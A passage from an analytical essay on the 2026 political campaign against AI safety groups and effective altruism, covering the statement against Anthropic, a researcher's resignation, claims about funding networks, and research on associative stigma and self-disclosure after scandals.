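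Musk did not sign the statement, but its links to him could be used to portray it as his work. CAIS titled it "Misanthropic", his favourite insult for Anthropic. Hendrycks emailed Babuschkin in 2023 before becoming an adviser to xAI. The website identifies Babuschkin as an xAI co-founder but lists Hendrycks only as the director of CAIS.

That portrayal would be weak on the facts. Babuschkin had left xAI more than a year earlier, in August 2025, and set up a firm to invest in AI safety research. Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents a huge data centre to Anthropic, so he earns money from Anthropic's growth while also competing with it. None of the signatories displayed on the site is a serving executive of OpenAI, Google or Meta, the competitors with the most to gain. CAIS could have put these facts on the website, along with a line about Hendrycks's work for xAI. It could also have chosen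 a different title, losing only the pun.

Nobody has tested whether breadth or rivalry influenced readers more. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share sale, but this doesn't settle the question, because investors had already seen the company's own warnings about human extinction and the statement added little to the S-1. Breadth probably mattered most to people deciding whether to read the statement. A legislator's adviser who read it would then need evidence for each charge, such as a date or a document, and this would matter much more than the signatories' motives.

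### The groups that stayed away

On the day of publication, Hendrycks wrote that "numerous AI safety groups" had privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. He concluded that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable". Dellinger quotes both remarks.

If true, this is the most serious claim anyone made about Anthropic that week, because it concerns the groups the public relies on for independent criticism. It is also the hardest to verify. Hendrycks named no groups and didn't say how many there were, though he could have done so without breaking a confidence. He described no threat from Anthropic and no grant that anyone had lost. He was also recruiting signatories, and people who turn down such a request often say they agree but can't sign, because that is kinder than calling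 the statement unfair.

The fear he described is still plausible. A group that tests models needs the company's permission to access them, and because so many people in the field work for AI companies, signing could strain friendships as well as budgets. Nobody had yet received much of the money at stake, a pattern that *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* had predicted.

The list of signatories is consistent with the same explanation but doesn't prove it. At least three came from FLI, which refuses donations from Anthropic and can draw on Vitalik Buterin's endowment. Several others came from PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against the race to superintelligence and had little reason to expect Anthropic's support. The displayed names include nobody from METR, Redwood Research or Coefficient Giving. Dependence on Anthropic may keep people quiet. It is equally possible that groups which already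 distrusted the company refused its money and welcomed a chance to condemn it, while groups that work with it do so because they think better of it. An anonymous survey asking directors which charges they accept and whether they expect money from Anthropic's staff would help separate the two explanations.

"Captured" is too strong a word for what Hendrycks reported. In 2023, CAIS depended mainly on money from Tuna and Moskovitz, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, yet CAIS still led the statement.

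A director who agreed with only some of the charges could have said so, rather than simply signing or saying nothing. She could have written that Anthropic was wrong to drop its promise to pause, that she took no view on its lobbying, and that her group had applied for a grant from one of its employees. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of today's AI, signed but added in a social media post that his worries were not confined to Anthropic. Lambert refused to sign and said in a post of his own which parts he believed.

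## The 2026 campaign against AI safety groups

In 2026, allies of President Trump said AI safety advocates were so loud because effective altruists, the left and the AI companies paid them to be. Many of the details behind this claim, about grants, marriages and former jobs, were true, and critics had been collecting them for years. Two months later, Dan Hendrycks made almost the opposite complaint, writing that Anthropic had nearly captured the groups meant to hold it accountable.

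### Two forerunners

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was using Moskovitz and Tuna's money to pay AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government, supplied the fellows. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) highlighted the most awkward details: Open Philanthropy had written on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation", and photographs showed at least two of them at a Senate forum on AI closed to journalists and the public. Experts told Politico that AI ruling humanity was far too speculative to worry about when facial recognition systems were already misidentifying Black people.

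The main reply is that the arrangement was legal and common. Congress has few technical staff and has long accepted fellows whose salaries outsiders pay. That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund a similar programme at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This is a good reason to reject the word "infiltrates", but it does less to address the worry about influence. A donor who pays for specialists in one kind of risk can expect legislators to hear more about that risk, even if he never instructs the fellows.

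In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the technology. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state AI laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Jason Kwon defended OpenAI's subpoenas the same week. TechCrunch covered the two men's comments together because both had suggested that some safety advocates were acting in their own interests or those of hidden billionaires.

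Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and he noted that California's SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. His reply answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but not the suspicion that Anthropic wanted rules it already followed.

A month later Sacks extended the charge to the whole field. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Sacks named Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz among its funders. As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy answered that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and that technology had drastically improved human well-being.

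Sacks's comparison is weak, because the two countries differ in far more than how much effective altruists spend in each. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors had bought American public opinion, they would presumably have wanted Americans to share their fears.

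### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because AI might cause human extinction. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested, or become his to keep, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

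Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also supported finding ways to slow development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, credited the chief executives with adding to the surge of attention. By 25 September, Coxon's post had 173 million views.

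Opponents of regulation responded within days. Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the reaction to Coxon as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, paused an interview at the podcast's conference to take a call from Trump, who called the fears of catastrophe a "hoax" to loud applause.

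On the same day, Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at the defence software company Palantir, published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* in The Free Press (Sankar, 2026). He called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and likened its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a small group who think they know the future and may force others to comply. Two days later, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

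### The White House joins in

The Defense Department made the same attack, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The posts were part of a wider set of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*).

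A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser blamed effective altruism for having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused it of preferring "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the network's builders and called their ties, including Daniela's marriage, "the Anthropic knot". The memo mentioned Bankman-Fried too, although he had nothing to do with its complaints about abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds.

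The attackers mixed accurate facts with claims those facts don't support, as in the headline *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026).

| Claim | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei helped to found effective altruism | He took its giving pledge early and wrote for GiveWell's blog; his sister married Holden Karnofsky | Two Oxford philosophers started the pledge in 2009, and 42 people signed before him |
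| Bankman-Fried was Anthropic's financial godfather | FTX bought about $500 million of its shares | The shares carried no votes, and FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold them |
| Someone orchestrated Coxon's resignation | Colleagues and chief executives backed his warning within days | He gave up his shares and accused his own employer of gambling with lives |
| Donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI | A few donors have given more than $1 billion | Most people's worries about AI differ from the donors' |

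Left-wing writers also attacked effective altruism. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, agreed with Trump that it deserved criticism but thought its excesses went far beyond gloom about AI. A few weeks later Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it as an excuse for hoarding wealth. The White House was calling the movement a left-wing plot against American technology, while The New Republic called it an ideology for technology billionaires. Both accusations have some basis. A survey that Forlini (2026) cites in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* found that 70% of the movement's members lean left, and the movement depends on a few very rich donors.

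### Who spread the attacks

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project tried to find out who was behind the criticism. He used AI tools to run keyword searches on X, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that had promoted the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Versions of all nine were already circulating, but each became much more common just after Coxon resigned.

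Johnston found that many of the most active accounts belonged to an overlapping group with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. The group included people from two industry-backed advocacy organisations, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and from Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. It also included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy, as well as *All-In* and the White House itself. Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

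Johnston's evidence is good enough to show that people with money at stake often repeated the attacks, but it is much weaker on how far those people caused them. He searched for wording used in the attacks and then looked at who had used it, so his sample left out critics who phrased their objections differently. It therefore can't show what share of all criticism of AI safety came from people with ties to industry. The jump in posts after 8 September is also weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any argument about AI attracts more posts in a week when AI leads the news. Posts by supporters of regulation would probably show a jump too if someone collected them the same way.

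Coordination is even harder to establish from posts, because investors who listen to the same podcast can repeat its argument without anyone organising them. Johnston reported heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who see fears about AI as industry hype, even though this complicates his conclusion.

He is also a party to the dispute. He runs a watchdog that campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, and OpenAI had subpoenaed it. He chose the nine categories and decided which ties to industry counted. But he wrote that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism", including the well-funded ones on his own side. His list of accounts is the most useful part of his work, because anyone can look up who pays them.

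### Many groups and a few donors

The critics' argument about concentrated funding is stronger than the one in the memo about shrimp. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction from AI and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She calls the result an "inflated ecosystem" built from the top down. Coefficient Giving provides a large share of the field's money, which supports her claim that the funding is concentrated.

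Suppose a senator's aide receives letters supporting a bill from ten nonprofits, including a think tank, a youth group and a testing laboratory. She may take them for ten separate judgements. If seven of them get most of their money from one foundation, she would be safer treating those seven as closer to one judgement. This applies even if the foundation told nobody what to write, since it may have chosen groups that already agreed with it.

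Social ties add to this. Karnofsky's path from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI's board and then to Anthropic is one example. People who live together, attend the same conferences and use the same discussion forum can make the same mistake, and few will have friends who would point it out. A critic can believe all of this without believing that these people are conspiring.

Adelstein answered that the groups share language more than plans, and that "the fact that some wealthy people agree" about a risk is no argument against it. He is right that AI is equally dangerous whoever pays for the research. But the aide has to decide how much weight to give ten letters on a subject she has no time to study, and who paid for them matters a good deal to that decision.

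The field is less uniform than Weiss-Blatt's map might suggest. The Center for AI Safety took Moskovitz's money and still led November's statement against Anthropic. Both sides also have concentrated funding. Basu reported that Sacks had blessed a midterm election operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. The aide should apply the same discount to letters from groups that share that money.

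An AI safety group could make the recipient's job easier by stating in each letter what share of its budget comes from its largest donor. Seven letters naming the same foundation would look bad together, but it would look worse if an opposing lobbyist supplied the figures instead.

### Conservatives under suspicion

Suspicion about money reached even Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation aimed at Trump's supporters. More than 60 people loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. But effective altruists had helped start the group. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some of Trump's allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a campaign that rich interests disguise as a grassroots one. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* went further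 and called the group a "censorship vehicle".

Sacks repeated the accusation. One member of Humans First, a conservative and effective altruist, was angry at the misrepresentation and asked other effective altruists how to fight back. His membership counts against the theory that the group is a front for the left. But the group's founders had made the accusation easier by recruiting famous conservatives to speak for a campaign that began elsewhere. They could have explained the campaign's origins in the letter and let Bannon say why he had signed anyway. This would have put off some readers, but probably the same ones who were put off when Dossier reported those origins.

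Many Republicans needed no persuasion from effective altruists to oppose the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress considered in 2025. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that she first thought of a child-protection law Texas had just passed, which the ban would undo. Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn also opposed the ban, and 99 senators voted to remove it.

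### What officials did

The campaign most clearly changed how the executive branch talked. Within a week, senior officials went from arguing about regulation to attacking a philosophy by name. Some had long been suspicious of the field's funding. A year earlier, the policy writer Anton Leicht had reported in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior administration officials were watching AI safety funding and "readily dismissing much input" that they could link to its major funders. He named no officials, so his account is hard to check. If it is right, a funding tie can lead officials to dismiss a group's input without anyone telling the group why.

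Personal dislike mattered too. Months before the memo, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird". The memo included Daniela Amodei even though she had tried to play down her links to effective altruism.

The attacks' effect on policy is less clear. In May 2026 the White House was considering reviewing advanced models before release because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed it. Trump then weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that the delay would help China. This was three months before the campaign against effective altruism, and their case rested on speed and competition. Their access to the president probably explains more of his decision than anything they said about Moskovitz.

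Congress continued to move in the opposite direction. By December 2025 it had twice rejected attempts to block state AI rules, as Axios reported in *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025). Within days of Coxon's post, three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate were backing the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The senators' agreement came before most of the attacks, so it does not show how well support for the bill survived them.

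Later events also suggest that the campaign had not discredited AI safety in Washington. According to headlines in the AI Safety Newsletter (2026), the United States and China began a dialogue on AI, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House, and the November midterms favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, wanted that election result, and candidates win for many reasons unrelated to AI. Still, if voters had come to see regulation as an effective altruist plot, candidates who supported it should have done worse.

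Basu found that people inside the AI companies feared that, in the longer term, warnings about catastrophe would come to sound like opposition to Trump. That could do more damage than losing any single bill, because a Republican legislator would then suffer politically for agreeing with a warning, however good the evidence.

### What the public thought

Polls from that autumn show widespread worry about AI, more among Democrats than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, in a survey taken on 18–21 September, when the attacks were at their height. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and observes that hostility to AI seems to have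 grown since the administration began its campaign.

At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Support that broad must include many Republicans. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans preferred slowing AI development to halting it.

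One poll points the other way. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), conducted on 1–5 October, found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The campaign may have helped, or alarm over Coxon may have been fading, but a change of four to six points between two surveys may also be partly due to chance. Most people still disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

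These results are weak evidence of whether the attacks damaged AI safety groups, because a person can think AI is dangerous and also think that the people warning about it are frauds. Pollsters have tended to ask about AI itself or about the companies. For instance, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest. That distrust could help independent groups but hurt any group that voters come to see as an arm of Anthropic.

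The campaign probably did less damage because hardly any Americans knew what effective altruism was. Most readers of "Americanism, not effective altruism" were being asked to reject something they had never heard of. Some will have looked it up and disliked what they found. Surveying people on whether they trust AI safety groups, and then on what they have heard about who funds them, would give a better idea of how many.

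### Dropping the label

Open Philanthropy had changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, shortly after Sacks attacked its "propaganda money". An organisation of that size needs months to prepare a new name, so the attack probably didn't prompt the change, although the timing looks suspicious. The organisation said it changed its name mainly because it planned to work with donors beyond Moskovitz and Tuna, which was a reasonable motive.

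The new name did little to protect Coefficient Giving from old associations. When Scribner explained effective altruism to Axios's readers ten months later, he described "Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked organization now known as Coefficient Giving" and then immediately discussed its $30 million grant to OpenAI. The change may work better with people who learn the new name first and never look further, but that doesn't describe opponents of AI regulation. A new name could even make things worse if a group used it to avoid questions about its past. Coefficient can at least answer that charge, because it has kept its old grants on its website.

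Good Ventures went further in 2024 by withdrawing from some causes, which kept it out of research on digital minds until October 2025. The White House memo nevertheless attacked effective altruists for their interest in machine minds. Curi and Caputo's article linked to a forum post about shrimp, and a funder that controls only its own grants can't stop others in the movement from writing such posts. The withdrawal clearly hurt the grantees who lost their funding, but it is much harder to find evidence that it protected Good Ventures.

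Leicht argued in September 2025 that AI safety organisations should keep away from attempts to build a popular movement, because opponents would blame respectable researchers for whatever "perceived crackpot protesters" did. He knew of research on other movements in which radical activists had made moderates look more reasonable. But he thought this worked only when the public could tell the two apart, which shared funders would make difficult in AI safety. He also thought that real public anger would look bought if people knew about the funding. He therefore wanted funders to dissociate themselves very clearly from movement-building, and preferred narrow groups with their own constituency, such as Encode with its young members.

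The suspicion around Humans First supports part of his warning. Yet the backlash of 2026 began after a company researcher resigned, and the critics targeted METR, a technical organisation that works with the companies it tests. Staying away from protesters would not have protected the researcher or METR. Encode, Leicht's model of an effective group, had already received a subpoena and faced accusations about its funding.

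Working quietly with officials also has risks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute among the results of this strategy. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and there was no organised public to punish him politically for it. By contrast, senators voted down the moratorium, by Leicht's own account because they believed the opposition came from ordinary voters. An AI safety group that wants that kind of support has to appear in public beside people it did not choose, including some who will embarrass it.

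## What research finds about association, distancing and disclosure

Economists, sociologists and psychologists have studied how other people's scandals affect the investors, actors, charities and office workers close to them. Some ran experiments, which can separate the effect of a tie from the effects of other events at the time. This is not possible using only the history of FTX or Musk. The studies did not involve AI, so their findings suggest what AI safety organisations might expect but do not measure it.

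### Who suffers for someone else's scandal

In the early 2000s three scandals hit Skandia, a Swedish insurance company. In one of them, the press revealed that close relatives of its top managers had rented apartments at very low prices. Skandia's mutual fund company had done nothing wrong, but its customers began to withdraw their money. Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve found in a 2009 study that customers also punished fund companies owned by other insurers, although those insurers had no part in the scandals. Greve later summarised the study for the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge.

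The innocent companies had the same type of owner as the guilty one, so some of their customers may simply have been cautious. After reading that one insurer's managers looked after their own families, a customer can sensibly wonder how other insurers treat the people whose savings they hold. Withdrawals don't show why customers made them. A legislator's aide could reason the same way about AI safety groups that share a funder, or that all rely on the same few people to vet their donors.

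Shunning people for their associations is harder to excuse as caution in the case of the Hollywood blacklist. In the early 1950s the film studios refused to employ about 300 actors, writers and others whom they suspected of communism. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao studied film employment from 1945 to 1960 to see whether the blacklist harmed people who were never on it but had worked with someone who later was. According to Stanford GSB (2010), such a connection reduced an artist's chances of finding work by 13%. For actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer, the drop was 20%. A single shared film was enough to reduce an artist's chances, even if it was made before the list existed.

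After a colleague was blacklisted, artists who had appeared in one of the ten biggest films at the box office were 16% less likely to find a job, compared with 10% for similar artists in less successful films. Oscar winners were 9% less likely to find one. Being well known therefore seems to have made a tie easier to notice, while a prize from one's peers seems to have given a little protection.

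*McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024), a later study, examined who punished actors accused of communist sympathies. It matched the accused with former co-stars whose careers had followed a similar path. For several years after the accusations, the accused appeared in about one fewer film or television title a year, roughly the average actor's yearly output. If the co-stars were also losing work, as the earlier study implies, the comparison understates the damage.

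Tan and Wang then looked at weekly box office figures from large American cities, focusing on films released around the time of the accusations, when studios had little chance to recast them. Neither revenue nor ticket prices fell for films involving the accused. The studios seem to have feared a boycott that never happened, though audiences may need longer than a film's run to organise one. Customers do sometimes leave, as Tesla's lost sales show.

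The first people to drop an AI safety group may be funders, employers and legislative staff who expect the public to be angry. Even if they are wrong about the public, the group still loses the grant or the meeting. A survey that finds no public anger would help the group mainly as evidence to show a nervous funder.

An organisation that waits for a scandal to fade may still be penalised for its ties after the person involved has been forgiven. In *Destigmatization and Its Imbalanced Effects in Labor Markets*, Negro and other colleagues returned to Hollywood's employment records to study the years when the blacklist was losing its force. By then, having worked with a blacklisted artist hurt people's job prospects more than having been on the list. The researchers' explanation is that employers recognised their prejudice against the listed artists and corrected for it, but did not notice that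 they were still marking down the artists' colleagues. A separate experiment on physical disability found the same imbalance. Employment records cannot confirm what employers were thinking. The pattern also depends on people deciding that the original stigma was unfair, so it is more likely to apply to groups with ties to Musk, whose politics many people may come to forgive, than to those that took money from a man convicted of fraud.

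#### Labels and rank

The spread of distrust also has limits. In *Once bitten, twice shy*, Chou, Myung and Hsu (2022) reported six studies, some using games about trusting other players with money and others using real charity donations. People who had recently seen a betrayal were less willing to trust a newcomer, but only if the newcomer belonged to the same group as the betrayer. Belonging in name was enough, even without evidence that the two behaved alike. The researchers attributed the effect to disappointed expectations.

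Surveys after the 2018 Oxfam scandal over sexual misconduct by the charity's staff in Haiti fit this finding. In Britain, the share of people with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in charities fell from 60% to 54%, Sight Magazine reported, citing a survey of 1,000 people. The scandal mainly hurt aid and development agencies, which people already trusted less, and did not hurt other kinds of charity. In Australia, Devpolicy (2018) found that trust in aid organisations dropped by a fifth of a point on an 11-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance.

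Both results resemble the surveys after FTX, in which few Americans connected Bankman-Fried with effective altruism. People who have never heard of a label can't extend their distrust of one person to others with that label. This gives some support for the decision by some groups to stop calling themselves effective altruist, though opponents can still apply the label, as the White House did in its memo.

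In experiments by the psychologist Takuya Sawaoka, people read about an employee charged with corporate fraud, then judged a colleague who had no part in it. They thought worse of the colleague and were less likely to recommend hiring him, according to Pacific Standard's *Are Ties to a Notorious Institution a Career Killer?* The effect was stronger when the wrongdoer was senior. A donor who provides most of a group's budget is more like a boss than one who gave a small grant eight years ago, though the comparison is inexact.

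The type of misconduct also matters. Kim, Byun and Raffiee (2025), in *Scandal, Associative Stigma, and Sorting in Labor Markets*, used employment records and randomised experiments to compare managers' misconduct at work with misconduct in their private lives. Professional misconduct tended to do more harm to the careers of the managers' staff and made them more likely to leave the industry. On this evidence, a financier who steals from customers should damage the people around him more than one who behaves badly at home. Many disputes in AI safety fall between these two categories. For instance, Musk's posts on X are personal opinions, but he also runs X.

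Kim and colleagues also found that the staff of disgraced managers tended to move to organisations with a history of managerial misconduct. Their experiments suggest that these workers expect rejection elsewhere and that employers with that history are more tolerant. If the same happens among nonprofits, a scandal could leave the people most affected working together, which would make the field look more suspicious to outsiders.

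Donors can also suffer for the people they support. *Guilty by Political Association* (Knill, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied companies whose political action committees had contributed to members of the US Congress involved in 172 scandals between 1992 and 2018. The companies' market value fell, relative to other firms, after the first media report. Part of the loss was reputational, and part came from the politician's reduced ability to help the companies. An AI safety group that befriends a tech leader for access also risks the second kind of loss. Anyone relying on Musk's friendship with Trump faced it when the two fell out in June 2025.

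In an average year, about a quarter of the companies that contributed to congressional campaigns had backed somebody who was in a scandal within the next two years, even though companies of that size can afford to research a politician thoroughly. A small nonprofit should therefore expect to have an embarrassing supporter sooner or later, and would do well to decide in advance what it will say.

### Cutting the tie

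Organisations do try to distance themselves. In August 2017 white supremacists held the Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and gave outsiders the impression that their views were common there. *When firms internalize political stigma* (2024), by Reuben Hurst of the University of Maryland, found that local employers responded by putting far more language in favour of diversity into their job advertisements. They did so although they had not organised the rally, and without needing proof that applicants blamed them for it. Hurst studied what employers did, so the finding leaves open whether the new wording reassured applicants or merely reminded them of the rally.

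Congress's House Un-American Activities Committee pressed the accused in Hollywood to answer questions about their politics and to name other communists. Tan and Wang found that the damage lasted longer for actors who refused to cooperate. Publicly breaking with former associates may therefore have shortened the punishment. But the actors chose whether to cooperate, and those who refused may have differed in other ways, such as how strongly they held their views. Those who cooperated often had to name more people, which shifted the harm to others. Some effective altruists had a similar worry in 2025, that disowning Musk would endanger his supporters inside the movement.

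An allegation can do harm before anyone knows whether it is true. *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment* (Viscusi, 2026) reports an experiment on a large, nationally representative sample. Employees' job prospects suffered when a prospective employer learned that they had been investigated, and the experiment included investigations that found no misconduct. An organisation that announces it is "reviewing its relationship" with a donor may likewise harm the donor and itself without having learned anything. It should not use the word "review" unless someone is conducting one.

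Advice about how to respond to one kind of scandal applies poorly to others. A 2012 study by Anastasiya Zavyalova and colleagues examined how companies' actions affected media coverage after they or their competitors sold harmful products. Another team repeated the work on data breaches in 2024 and got mixed results, according to FORRT's *Managing the Message*, an entry in a database of replications. The second team concluded that companies should respond differently to misfortune than to misconduct. Most groups that took money from Bankman-Fried would call their situation misfortune. Their critics, who had read about the warnings of 2018, saw at least some misconduct by the leaders who received those warnings, so a response suited to misfortune would sound evasive to them.

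### Getting the bad news out first

Lawyers have long advised clients to reveal damaging information before the other side does, a tactic researchers call stealing thunder. In an early experiment, mock jurors heard damaging evidence about a defendant either from his own lawyer or from the prosecution. They found him more credible and were less likely to convict him when his own lawyer brought it up. Later experiments found similar benefits for companies in a crisis.

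The evidence is weaker for nonprofits. In *Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?* (2019), Willems and Faulk asked American adults to imagine that they had given $100 the year before to EarthLove, a fictitious charity. Some then read about fraud at the charity, and some of those also learned who had revealed it. Everyone said how much they would give this year. The first two experiments had 298 and 214 participants. The third had 2,371, combined both designs and used two kinds of fraud, one by a single employee and one by three board members.

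| What people read | Average gift, one employee at fault | Average gift, three board members at fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fraud (one group, shown in both columns) | $101.50 | $101.50 |
| Fraud, with nothing about who revealed it | $74.28 | $58.88 |
| The charity revealed it | $77.98 | $64.21 |
| A newspaper revealed it | $75.72 | $54.82 |
| Both revealed it | $73.35 | $55.42 |

News of fraud greatly reduced donations, by almost as much whoever reported it. When board members were at fault, the average gift fell by about $43, and a charity that came forward recovered about $5 of that. The differences among the groups that read about fraud were small enough to be chance. Willems and Faulk had designed the third experiment to detect a recovery of about a quarter of the loss in the severe case, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. There was a hint of a benefit in people's ratings of the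 charity's trustworthiness, which differed among the four groups that read about the board members' fraud, and the researchers thought that coming forward might be the start of rebuilding trust.

In the second experiment, people offered $99.60 on average when only the charity revealed the employee's fraud, but $55.34 when a newspaper revealed it too. With many more participants, the gap shrank to less than $5, which is a reason to be wary of small studies.

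Several features of the design limit what an AI safety group can learn from it. The gifts were imaginary, and participants read the same description of the fraud whoever had revealed it. A real organisation that speaks first chooses its own words and may include facts that a reporter would leave out. Willems and Faulk suspect that wording matters more than who is speaking. They point to an experiment by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues in which a press release did not reduce trust but a newspaper article about the same events did. They also cite a study of real financial records in which nonprofits that reported their own fraud suffered less financially, though organisations that report fraud may be better run in other ways. Finally, EarthLove's own people had committed the fraud, which is much more serious than accepting a gift from someone who later turns out to be a thief.

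An organisation's reputation before a scandal may affect how much it benefits from disclosing the scandal itself, but studies conflict on how. In *Should the shady steal thunder?*, Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) gave 273 Dutch participants different versions of a company crisis. Participants trusted companies with a good reputation more, and were more willing to buy from them, when those companies broke the news themselves. An earlier experiment found that self-disclosure helped companies with a poor reputation but made no difference to well-regarded ones, so neither result alone is a sound basis for a plan.

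Studies agree more that people resist being managed. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder, or disclosing damaging information before others do, worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. A group that publishes its donor list could lose some of the benefit by also issuing a press release praising its own transparency. Other experiments, on doctors and politicians, found that people who confessed seemed more trustworthy if they explained why they were coming forward or how they had discovered the problem, which they could do without revealing more about what had happened.

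Misconduct also damages trust in nonprofits more than in businesses, because people expect better of nonprofits. In three experiments, a total of 1,372 people read that an organisation, which they believed to be either a nonprofit or a business, had committed fraud, exploited women or treated workers unethically. The researchers had considered whether a reputation for doing good would earn a charity some forgiveness, but found no sign of it. The result is discouraging for AI safety groups, which ask people to believe an unfamiliar warning largely on trust. It may also help explain why Anthropic attracted so much anger for dropping a promise that many of its competitors had never made.

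Disclosing too much information can also cause problems. Matthew Hall, Zhengqi Guo and Leona Wiegmann studied how charities use financial accounts to win back individual donors after a scandal, and concluded that the same figures could have contradictory effects on different people. In Monash University's *Too little accountability and too much information hurts embattled charities*, Hall suggests that charities adapt their disclosures to the type of donor. A group that also deals with legislators and reporters can do this safely enough if everybody can find the same figures and some people get a shorter summary, but giving different facts to different audiences is risky.

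### Naming the funder

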